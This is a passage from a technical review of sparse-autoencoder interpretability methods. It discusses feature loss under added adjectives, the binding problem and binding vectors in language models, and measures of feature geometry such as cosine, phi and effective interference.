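Patching also assumes that a feature means much the same thing in similar contexts. If a dictionary has features for "shovel" and features for "yellow", we would expect "yellow shovel" to activate both. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put each of 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives, and recorded which features were active at the noun before and after.

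Typically, 20–60% of the features active on the bare noun were inactive in the longer phrase. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth. Results were broadly similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and across several kinds of SAE. But in artificial data built from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs combined feature sets as expected.

Some of the lost features were still present in the network. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. At the layer where these features disappeared, about 80% of them had an encoder value near zero at the noun, so they had fallen just below the threshold without being strongly suppressed.

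Interference from the adjective's features may push some features below the threshold, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference can explain losses this large. Feature absorption is another possible explanation, but SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern.

The study does not include patching, so it doesn't show that the losses change the network's behaviour. It also counts a feature that drops from barely active to barely inactive as a complete loss, and the network may really represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. The result is still a warning for feature circuits, because a gradient score is zero for a feature just below its threshold. A circuit found on one wording could therefore lose nodes and edges when someone adds an adjective, even if the underlying activation has changed little.

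### Features of the data or features of the model

More fundamentally, an SAE may find features of the data instead of the features the model computes with. It is trained to give a compact description of the activations at one place in the model, without information about the later layers. Those layers may divide the activations differently.

A dictionary could learn features that describe a network's activations accurately but that the network doesn't use. For example, a network might take two numbers as input and treat them as independent, even though the pairs in its training data always fall on a complicated curve. A dictionary trained on its activations could then learn a feature for each small segment of the curve.

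Compositions cause a similar problem. Suppose activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and the later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features can give each combination its own feature, so only one is active at a time. Separate features for colour and shape would require two to be active at once. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, even though the later layers use colour and shape separately.

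Whether sparsity favours combinations depends on the data. For example, if each of two groups has three active features, describing every pair takes nine features, while describing the groups separately takes six. Either way, the sparser description may not be the one that the later layers use.

A dictionary can also find directions that are only by-products of a computation. For example, ten neurons can together approximate x², with a single weighted sum of their values carrying the result to the next layer. A dictionary trained on these neurons could find several other directions that vary with x and look meaningful. If a layer computes thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, the directions that matter become hard to pick out. The example is also a problem for neuron circuits, because no single neuron carries the weighted sum that the next layer uses.

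If changing a feature changes the output, that does not prove the model uses the feature. Changing a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will also affect the output, and the test cannot tell the two apart. The dormant routes described above are a further complication. Such tests do rule out directions with no effect, and the classifier that Marks and colleagues edited shows that they can have practical value.

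Others object that a readable description is useful even if it divides things differently from the model. Knowing which concepts are present would already be valuable, and one can recover the influence of "red" by adding up the influences of "red square" and "red circle". But the same defence works for neurons, which describe the activations exactly. If it is enough that a researcher could recombine the units later, there is no special reason to think a dictionary's units are the right ones, and the dictionary was supposed to find the correct combinations itself.

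Transcoders partly address the criticism by using information from both sides of an MLP layer. But if the layer merely rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder can still learn features for the curve's segments and use them to predict the rotated segments. Whether such examples are typical of language models is an open question. They show that good reconstruction is not sufficient evidence, but not that existing dictionaries usually fail.

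### Choosing directions by their downstream effects

If the trouble is that a dictionary ignores later layers, one could let those layers help to choose the features. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had tried this with a method that works backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

1. Collect a layer's activations and find their principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
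2. Calculate how strongly each direction influences each feature already chosen in the next layer, using gradients on many inputs.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to these gradients. This rotates the axes so that they line up with the main routes of influence and orders them by importance.
4. Drop directions with almost no influence on the next layer.

So activations must vary along a direction, and that direction must have a downstream effect. In the tiny network above, all hidden activations lie along (1, 0, 1), so the first step would keep only this direction and make a dormant patch impossible.

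The researchers then computed edges with integrated gradients and tested them directly by ablation, setting the source feature to zero when calculating one target and leaving it unchanged for all others. The SAE circuits lacked this kind of edge test. They compared against plain principal components, which don't account for later layers.

The results were encouraging on small networks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the new directions always needed fewer edges to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. The method also found a single direction per layer for the difference between animals and vehicles, while principal components spread that difference over several directions. Setting one of these features to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6%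 to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the feature was labeled correctly.

Results were mixed for five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The method removed more irrelevant directions than principal components did. It also needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five models, but fewer across the MLP layer in only three. Its features were not consistently easier to interpret.

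With either method, the researchers could ablate 80–95% of the edges in GPT-2 small while increasing the loss by less than 0.1. The new method did slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. The first four directions tracked position in the text, while most others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form was not suitable for large language models. They suspect the cause is its assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which superposition would violate. They propose extending the method to larger sets of directions.

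## Why might a list of active features leave out something the network uses?

Most of the problems so far come from faults in a dictionary, which may leave part of an activation unexplained or divide it differently from how the later layers do. Even with a perfect dictionary, a list of the active features and their strengths might be incomplete, because it leaves out how the feature directions lie relative to one another and which features belong together.

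### Rebuilding an activation space from a list

In 2024 Jake Mendel proposed a test of this idea in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. If we fully understand an activation space, he argues, someone else should be able to build a working copy of it from our explanation alone. With an SAE, the explanation would be a list of perhaps 100 million features described in words, plus the statement that every activation is a sum of the active features' directions. Any set of nearly orthogonal directions should work.

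Mendel assumes for the sake of argument that SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly and that the descriptions of their features predict exactly when each feature is active. A copy of the activations built from these descriptions would have the right features active on every input, but the features' directions would be random. In some language models, the representations of the weekdays lie in order around a circle. In the copy, Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to a feature for legal language. Mendel concludes that the copy contains less information and would be less useful to a model.

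Whether this is a real loss depends on how many features share the space. If there are fewer features than dimensions, a later layer can undo the random placement, because a linear map can send seven nearly orthogonal directions to any seven points, including points on a circle. This no longer works with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Suppose a thousand animal features share fifty dimensions and a later layer needs the animal's size. A single dot product can give the size of all thousand if the directions are arranged by the animals' attributes. With random directions, the layer has only fifty weights to fit a thousand sizes, so the best dot product explains about 50/1,000, or 5%, of the variation in size. The layer could instead detect each animal separately and look up its size, but this would take many more neurons.

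Handing over the SAE's decoder matrix, which contains every feature direction, would avoid the problem. Mendel says this breaks the rules of the test, because the explanation has to use concepts that both people understand, and nobody understands what the arrangement of numbers in the matrix means. The network's own weight matrices would also allow someone to rebuild the activation space, but nobody regards those as an explanation.

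His evidence that the arrangement has structure comes partly from UMAP, a method that draws many-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. Maps of SAE features show rich structure, whereas random placement would produce a shapeless cloud. He also cites feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, and argues that a feature's location is closely tied to its meaning.

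Mendel sees three possible outcomes. There may be no general theory, only separate explanations for particular circles and clusters. A theory of arrangement might supplement superposition, for example by placing features on a tree, though a tree would not explain a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. For example, in a space where distance corresponded to difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about blue things and sentences about boats. A clustering method would find both groups, even though the space was built from distances, not from groups.

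Mendel also worries that a method may find structure in the data that the model doesn't use. A striking map of features is therefore not evidence that later layers depend on how the features are arranged.

### The red square and the blue circle

A list of features can also fail to say which property belongs to which object. Suppose a network represents a picture of a red square and a blue circle as a sum of four feature directions:

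red + square + blue + circle

A picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same sum, so no later layer could distinguish the two pictures. Psychologists call this the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network might solve it.

In additive matrix binding, the network multiplies each object's vector by a different matrix before adding them:

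r = A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

If A and B are random rotations, A·red and B·red are nearly orthogonal, though both stand for red. A later layer can check whether the first object is red by taking the dot product of the vector r with A·red, which is about 1 if it is and about 0 if it isn't. The matrices act as slots for data. Attention heads do something similar when they pass information through their output matrices. A network could even store a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, by repeatedly applying one matrix to left branches and another to right branches.

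A dictionary trained on such vectors would probably find one feature for "red" in the first slot and another for "red" in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features, and they could complicate patching. Suppose an attention layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, so that toxic content appears both as a direction v and as Av. The strength along Av may predict toxic output well. But subtracting Av leaves v in place, so the direction that best predicts the behaviour may not be the best one for changing it.

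Another scheme multiplies the two vectors instead of adding them. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The outer product of a colour and a shape is a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns. Adding up the tables for the two objects in each picture gives

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle: red row | 1 | 0 |
| Red square and blue circle: blue row | 0 | 1 |
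| Blue square and red circle: red row | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square and red circle: blue row | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the first picture's table by the vector for "square" returns "red". The drawback is that two vectors of length n give a table of n² numbers, which the network would have to compress. With m features there are m² possible pairs, and a dictionary might need a feature for each. Many pairs would be too rare for the dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word might be common enough to get a feature, but the combination might not be. They call such missing features dark matter.

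A related scheme combines two vectors of zeros and ones by shuffling the entries of one and marking where it then differs from the other. Given the result and either original vector, one can recover the other. Wattenberg and Viégas find it less obvious how a transformer would implement the table or this scheme. Studies that looked for such schemes in real networks had mixed results.

In text, the two objects usually occur at different tokens, so the network can represent them in separate vectors and only has to record which tokens go together. It could add the position of one token to the other's vector, as a pointer, or give both tokens the same identifier. The relation is then a match between two activations, and a list of the features in either one alone would not include it. Some relations may instead be encoded as distances between vectors. In BERT, an older language model, the squared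 distance between two words' vectors after a fixed linear map is approximately the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree.

Wattenberg and Viégas present these problems as conjectures worked out in idealised settings. A list of features could also handle binding by including combined features such as "red square", but it wouldn't show that "red square" and "red circle" share a colour. That information could still be present in how close the two features' directions are.

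### Binding in language models

There is direct evidence that language models use something like identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the activation at each name is a sum,

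Γ(name, k) = f(name) + b(k)

where f(name) represents the name and b(k), the binding vector, marks it as part of pair k. The countries have their own binding vectors, and the model answers by finding the country whose mark matches the name's.

To test this on LLaMA-30B, they used 500 examples to estimate the average difference between the marks of the first and second pairs. They swapped the marks on the two countries by adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other. Accuracy for the original pairing fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, so the model placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the names' marks had the same effect, and swapping both sets of marks restored accuracy to 97% or more. Using random vectors of the same length instead made almost no difference.

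In a smaller LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt kept one pair's mark fixed and moved the other's across a plane. Accuracy was near 50%, which is chance for two pairs, when the marks were close together, and high when they were far apart, even for combinations of marks the researchers had made up. The model evidently depends on the distance between two marks rather than on a fixed set of them. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that marks could therefore be more or less random from one text to the next, in which case a dictionary would have nothing to learn.

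In practice, the marks seem more regular than that. In the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, the task's own marks gave 88% accuracy, marks from a task about fruit gave 80%, and marks from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. The marks may partly encode order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, whether or not the text relates them, and affects how the model binds them. If a dictionary had features for "first pair" and "second pair", a list of active features could include the marks and lack only the comparison between tokens.

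Order is not enough for longer lists, though. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of prompts that separate three cues. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. They then patched the last token's residual stream from that prompt into the original. The answer should be jam if the patch carries the position "second", ale if it carries the name "Ann", and pie if it carries a direct pointer to the answer.

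All three cues had an effect across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the position cue almost alone determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour in the middle. There, its influence spread over neighbouring groups, and the model relied more on the other cues. All three cues combined predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A researcher who patches only the order feature might see little change in the middle of a list and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use order there.

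### One activation, two sets of features

A list may also have to leave out one of two sets of features that the network uses. In the earlier example of a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, each animal has a direction from which later layers can read whether it is present. Fifty further directions, for attributes such as size and furriness, span the same fifty dimensions, so each animal's direction is a combination of attribute directions. Some later circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal in the room is bad for people with allergies. Each of the 1,050 features is a single number that a dot product can read at least approximately, but the activation isn't a sum over all of them.

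An example with two attributes and one animal shows why. Suppose size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1), and bear is (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6).

1. The dot products with the three directions are 1 for bear, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness, and later circuits use all three numbers.
2. The animal feature alone gives the full activation: 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.6).
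3. The attribute features alone also give the full activation: 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.6).
4. All three together give (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the activation.

Halving all the strengths makes the sum correct, but the dictionary's strengths then no longer match the values the circuits read. The circuit that reads furriness still receives 0.6, but half comes from the bear feature and half from the furriness feature. If a researcher sets the furriness feature to zero, the circuit still receives 0.3, so the patch underestimates how much the circuit depends on furriness.

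Choosing only the animals or only the attributes is no better, because either choice complicates some circuits. With only animals in the dictionary, the diagram of an elephant circuit is simple, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small edges, one from each animal. Using only attributes simplifies the size circuit but gives the elephant circuit fifty edges. Both dictionaries have this problem even though they reconstruct the activation perfectly.

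Certain combinations of attributes would have circuits of their own, and a diagram made only of attributes would obscure those circuits, much as a diagram made only of neurons does. This holds even though an elephant here is only a combination of attributes, which is why some critics reply that the attributes are the real units. If two animals had exactly the same attributes, the network couldn't tell them apart. But the example doesn't depend on attributes defining the animals completely. The animals could have fifty more dimensions in which their directions are random, and the two kinds of circuit would still read overlapping parts of the activation.

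The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown how often real networks work this way. It also depends on the animal directions being arranged meaningfully, because if they were random, no attribute direction would carry useful information.

### Do correlations already fix the arrangement?

Mendel's test allows a more generous list, which also includes how strongly each feature correlates with every other. Some readers object that this gives the game away, because a full table of correlations fixes the whole arrangement except for a rotation. For dot products, this is simple geometry:

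|dᵢ − dⱼ|² = |dᵢ|² + |dⱼ|² − 2 dᵢ · dⱼ

The dot products between decoder vectors, including each vector's product with itself, determine every length and every distance. The set can then only be rotated or reflected as a whole, which makes no difference if the later weights change to match. On this view, circles and clusters add no information beyond the correlations.

But a correlation measures how often two features are active together in text. A table of correlations determines the dot products, which describe how the features' directions are arranged in the network, only if some rule converts one into the other. For 100 million features, the table would also have about five quadrillion pairs, and Mendel himself is unsure whether a large table of this kind counts as something a person understands. The objection would be much stronger if one short rule produced the correlations and another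 converted them into directions. Two studies from 2026 propose such rules.

### Why related features lie close together

Elhage and colleagues experimented mostly with unrelated, made-up features. Overlap between feature directions was harmful in those experiments, so the network kept it small and filtered out what remained. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can help when features tend to occur together.

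They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". For each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which words occurred as a vector of zeros and ones. They then trained an autoencoder to compress this vector into m numbers and recover it. Here each word is a feature, so the researchers know the correct features in advance. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and wⱼ is its direction, the reconstruction of word i is

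f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum over other words is the interference. Suppose the squared length for "Christmas" is 0.8, its dot product with each of "December", "snow" and "carol" is 0.2, and the constant is −0.4. If all four words are present, the output for "Christmas" is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1, the correct value. If "Christmas" occurs alone, the output is only 0.4. If "December" and "snow" occur without it, the constant cancels their combined contribution of 0.4. The related words are evidence that "Christmas" is present, while the constant and the ReLU prevent most false alarms. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

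Letting related words overlap also allows smaller weights. To keep words apart by filtering, each word's direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. If the autoencoder instead keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most, the squared lengths add up to m, for instance 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement. This arrangement works well only if most of the variation in the data lies in those m directions, as it often does in text.

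The results fit this explanation. With m = 200, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at m = 800, where the network had more room, and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months lay in order around a circle, because each month occurs more often with its neighbours than with months half a year away. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. In a simpler test with 12 made-up features whose correlations formed a cycle, the circle appeared only when there were fewer than six dimensions. With more dimensions, the network placed features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it kept them separate.

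Words connected with the Beatles show the benefit of constructive interference most clearly. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" on its own. In real text, the autoencoder explained more than half of the variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". But constructive interference doesn't replace filtering. In a model with m = 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a modest standard, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

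Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no cities were correlated. The network still arranged the 1,000 cities as a map. In their terms, it represents coordinates (value-coding features), not only which city is present (presence-coding features). Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. So the network uses two coordinates that a list of 1,000 separate city features would obscure.

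### Deriving circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, go further and calculate the shapes from the statistics of text. They start with word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the vectors follow the main eigenvectors of a table M whose entries are approximately

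Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Their key assumption is that for words such as months, Mᵢⱼ depends only on how far apart the two are in time. January and March should be related as strongly as June and August. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Let a season's entry with itself be 1, with each neighbouring season 0.4, and with the opposite season 0:

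| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue, 1.8, belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same value for every season and so doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue, 1, belongs to both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). With these two as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. The last eigenvalue, 0.2, belongs to (1, −1, 1, −1), a faster wave that moves spring and autumn slightly to one side of the circle's plane and summer and winter slightly to the other.

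In general, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves. When the relation between words fades exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years, the slowest waves are the largest. The first two coordinates of a cyclic concept therefore trace a circle, and the rest add ripples. A sequence that doesn't repeat, such as the years of history, gives an open curve with ripples. The predictions closely match the shapes Karkada and colleagues measured in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. The approach also works roughly for the positions of American states.

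The circle doesn't depend on the months occurring together. The researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the table and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. With "May" left out because it has other meanings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to place the months, but number words, which are not seasonal, could not place them.

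This also weakens the objection that the arrangement only reflects the features' correlations with one another, because here the entries for pairs of months were missing and the arrangement came from the rest of the vocabulary.

### Which parts of Mendel's claim remain

Both studies confirm Mendel's claim that the placement of directions contains information, and neither supports the view that any nearly orthogonal directions will do. They also rule out a more careful version of the standard view, that only the total interference on a feature matters, not its source. Interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", whereas the same amount from an unrelated word would do harm.

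His claim that superposition cannot explain the arrangement holds up less well. If features can correlate, compression produces both clusters and circles without a new theory. This is close to his second option, a theory that supplements superposition. For the months of the year, a short explanation could now pass much of his test: the closer two months are in the year, the more strongly their names are related, and the network compresses these relations into limited space.

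That rule covers only part of what he wants to explain. Karkada and colleagues derive it for word embeddings, whose vectors don't change with context, and they say the structure of hierarchical concepts remains unexplained. Features deep in a language model may also stand for things that no single word expresses, and Prieto and colleagues' simple autoencoder doesn't include these.

For patching, the most important claim is that the arrangement matters to the network's computation, and the two explanations can count both for and against it. If compression alone can arrange the months in a circle, finding the circle in a language model is no evidence that later layers use it. The autoencoder only recovers the months. Karkada and colleagues believe that models exploit such shapes, but they cite other studies for this and don't intervene on a language model. Experiments that change the arrangement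 and measure the effect, as with the city coordinates and the binding vectors, provide better evidence.

Word co-occurrence statistics don't solve the binding problem. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a record of which words occur, or of how often they occur together, is the same for both. Such statistics may explain where the features for "dog" and "man" lie, but they can't explain how a network represents which one did the biting.

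## How are distances and relations between features measured?

Two features can be close by one measure and far apart by another. For example, they can point in nearly the same direction but never be active on the same text, or always be active together but point in unrelated directions. Calling features "close" therefore means little without naming the measure, and a researcher who wants to test whether a network uses the arrangement of its features has to choose a measure first.

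### The angle between decoder vectors

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Since a feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by the feature's value, to the activation, the cosine between two decoder vectors also shows how far a patch on one feature moves the activation along the other's direction. If two decoder vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.3, raising the first feature by 2 also moves the activation 0.6 along the second feature's direction.

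Whether a cosine counts as large depends on the number of dimensions. Cosines between random directions in n dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and a cosine of 0.1 would be very unusual for a single random pair. But a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and a handful of them would exceed 0.11 by chance alone.

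Random directions are also a poor baseline, and other feature pairs from the same dictionary are a fairer one, because dictionaries don't spread their vectors evenly. In one dictionary trained on about 2,000 MLP neurons, cosines between frequently active features had four times the variance of cosines between random directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the spread of Gemma-2-2B's decoder vectors. The curve implies nearly nine times as much variance along the main direction as along the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times as much at layer 0.

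Averaging cosines can hide the structure a researcher is looking for. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each day of the week, with the seven directions evenly spaced around a circle. The table compares the days in calendar order with an arrangement in which each day sits two places after the previous day.

| Days apart in the week | Cosine, days in order | Cosine, each day two places on |
|---|---|---|
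| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 |
| Average over all pairs | −0.167 | −0.167 |

The average cosine is the same for any order of the days. Seven evenly spaced vectors add up to zero, so their 21 pairwise cosines always add up to −3.5. Mendel similarly argues in his essay for Apollo Research that the interesting finding about weekdays in language models is their order, which high cosines between them would not show.

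Cosines are no better at identifying opposites. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, researchers picked 20 pairs of features with opposite labels, such as "happy" and "sad", from dictionaries at layers 10 and 20. Their average cosine was close to that of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder vectors. A search through the whole dictionary found nearly opposite vectors, but their meanings weren't opposite. At layer 10, the pair with the lowest cosine (−0.99) was a feature for "Great" in titles and one for questions about measurements.

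The researchers also added the "happy" direction to the network's activations while it answered "How are you?", and 7 of 20 answers became happier. Subtracting the direction made only 2 of 20 sadder and had no effect on 15. So "sad" does not seem to be the opposite of "happy", at least for these two features.

The test is small, and it relies on short labels that may describe the features badly. Two features can also be opposed in one respect and still have a cosine near zero. Suppose the first coordinate represents emotion in general and the second represents pleasantness, with "happy" at (1, 1) and "sad" at (1, −1). They are opposite in pleasantness, but their shared emotion component cancels this out, so the cosine is 0.

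### The angle between encoder vectors

The same formula applied to encoder vectors, cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), measures whether two features read the same direction from the activation. The result can be quite different from the decoder cosine, because a feature's own encoder and decoder vectors are not fully aligned. In the Gemma dictionaries, the average cosine between the two was between 0.72 and 0.76. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median of 0.5 for another dictionary.

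That dictionary also had a cluster of rarely active features with almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors, and 95% of them activated at once on one input. They look like separate features when compared by decoder cosine, although their high encoder cosines show that they all detect the same thing. Neither cosine measures how one feature drives another across layers. That effect depends on the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later one's encoder vector, or, for attention, on query-key products.

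The cosine similarity between two features' encoder vectors doesn't account for the thresholds at which the features activate. Suppose two features share an encoder vector, but one activates when its dot product with the activation exceeds 1 and the other when it exceeds 3. Their cosine similarity is 1, yet the second feature is active on only some of the inputs that activate the first.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active, which makes it possible to check whether one feature's set contains another's. A feature for poodles, for example, should be active only where a feature for dogs is active. Cosine similarity cannot express containment because it is symmetric. The resulting hierarchy describes how the dictionary's features are related and may not match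 the one people would draw. Feature absorption can break the containment, because the dog feature may then stay off for poodles. Containment can also fail in SAEs that keep only the k highest scores on each input, since a feature can drop out just because others scored higher.

### How often features are active together

Co-activation needs no vectors at all, only counts. If feature i is active in nᵢ stretches of text, feature j in nⱼ, and both in nᵢⱼ, the Jaccard similarity is

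J = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

This is the share of stretches with both features among those with at least one. Its weakness is that two common features overlap a great deal by chance. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, corrects for this:

φ = (m₁₁ m₀₀ − m₁₀ m₀₁) / √(nᵢ (N − nᵢ) nⱼ (N − nⱼ))

Here N is the number of stretches, m₁₁ counts those with both features, m₀₀ those with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those with only one of the two. With N = 1,000, two examples show the difference:

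| | nᵢ | nⱼ | Both | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common, unrelated features | 900 | 900 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| A general feature and a narrow one within it | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Jaccard similarity ranks the unrelated pair far above the related one. Dividing the number of joint occurrences by the smaller of nᵢ and nⱼ gives 1 for the related pair, because one of its features occurs only where the other does.

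Both measures ignore how strongly the features are active, and both depend on the length of text examined. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are seldom active on the same token but often active in the same paragraph, so they could appear unrelated or closely related depending on which length is used.

Li and colleagues used such counts to test whether features that are often active together also lie near each other. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features by co-activation alone. When they used two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they used three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers.

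To compare these groups with the geometry, they grouped the features again by the cosines between decoder vectors and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The result differed by 954 standard deviations from a control in which they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder vector, and tested it on features it had not seen. Its result differed by 74 standard deviations from a control in which they replaced the decoder vectors with random directions. Of the five co-activation measures they tried, phi matched the geometry best.

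These figures rule out chance but do not measure the strength of the link, because with 16,000 features even a weak link can be many standard deviations from zero. The controls also do not test whether the network uses the groups. Prieto and colleagues showed that compression alone can place related features near one another. The link between cosine and phi was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

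### Weighting an angle by use

A cosine gives an overlap the same weight whether the two features are active together constantly or never. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine it with co-activation in a quantity they call effective interference:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) E[fᵢ fⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

The decoder vectors have length one, so ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Both features are active on a share π of inputs, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

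Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are never active together have an effective interference of 0. Two features with a cosine of only 0.05 have an effective interference of 0.04 if they are active together on 20% of inputs with an average product of 4. Two features with a cosine of 0.4 that are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 10, also have an effective interference of 0.04. Because different combinations can give the same total, Costa and Tolooshams also report the cosine, the frequency of joint activation and the average product separately.

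The quantity comes from the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.2, the squared length of their sum is 4 + 9 + 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 15.4. The last term, 2.4, arises only because the features overlap and are active together.

Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder vectors had to be identical, the total squared overlap between decoder vectors rose during training, but the squared effective interference peaked and then fell. A researcher who looked only at angles would therefore conclude that interference kept growing. Training apparently reduced the overlap between features that are active together while allowing other features to overlap.

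In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, by contrast, features that were often strongly active together tended to have decoder vectors with positive cosines. Interactions between features, counting both positive and negative ones, made up about 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction. But one feature's encoder vector was nearly orthogonal to the other's decoder vector, so the overlap between their decoder vectors hardly affected how the encoder distinguished them.

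The angles between features depend partly on how the researcher builds the dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have different patterns of cosines because one has a more flexible encoder, and such a difference is not evidence about the network.

A positive effective interference value means only that the cross term is positive, which may not improve the reconstruction or affect the network's behaviour. The value can also change when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several.

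### Differences between pairs of features

In the example of "happy" at (1, 1) and "sad" at (1, −1), subtracting one vector from the other gives (0, 2), which contains only the opposition. A difference removes whatever two features share, so it can isolate a relation that cosines between the features themselves miss. The classic case comes from word embeddings:

king − man ≈ queen − woman

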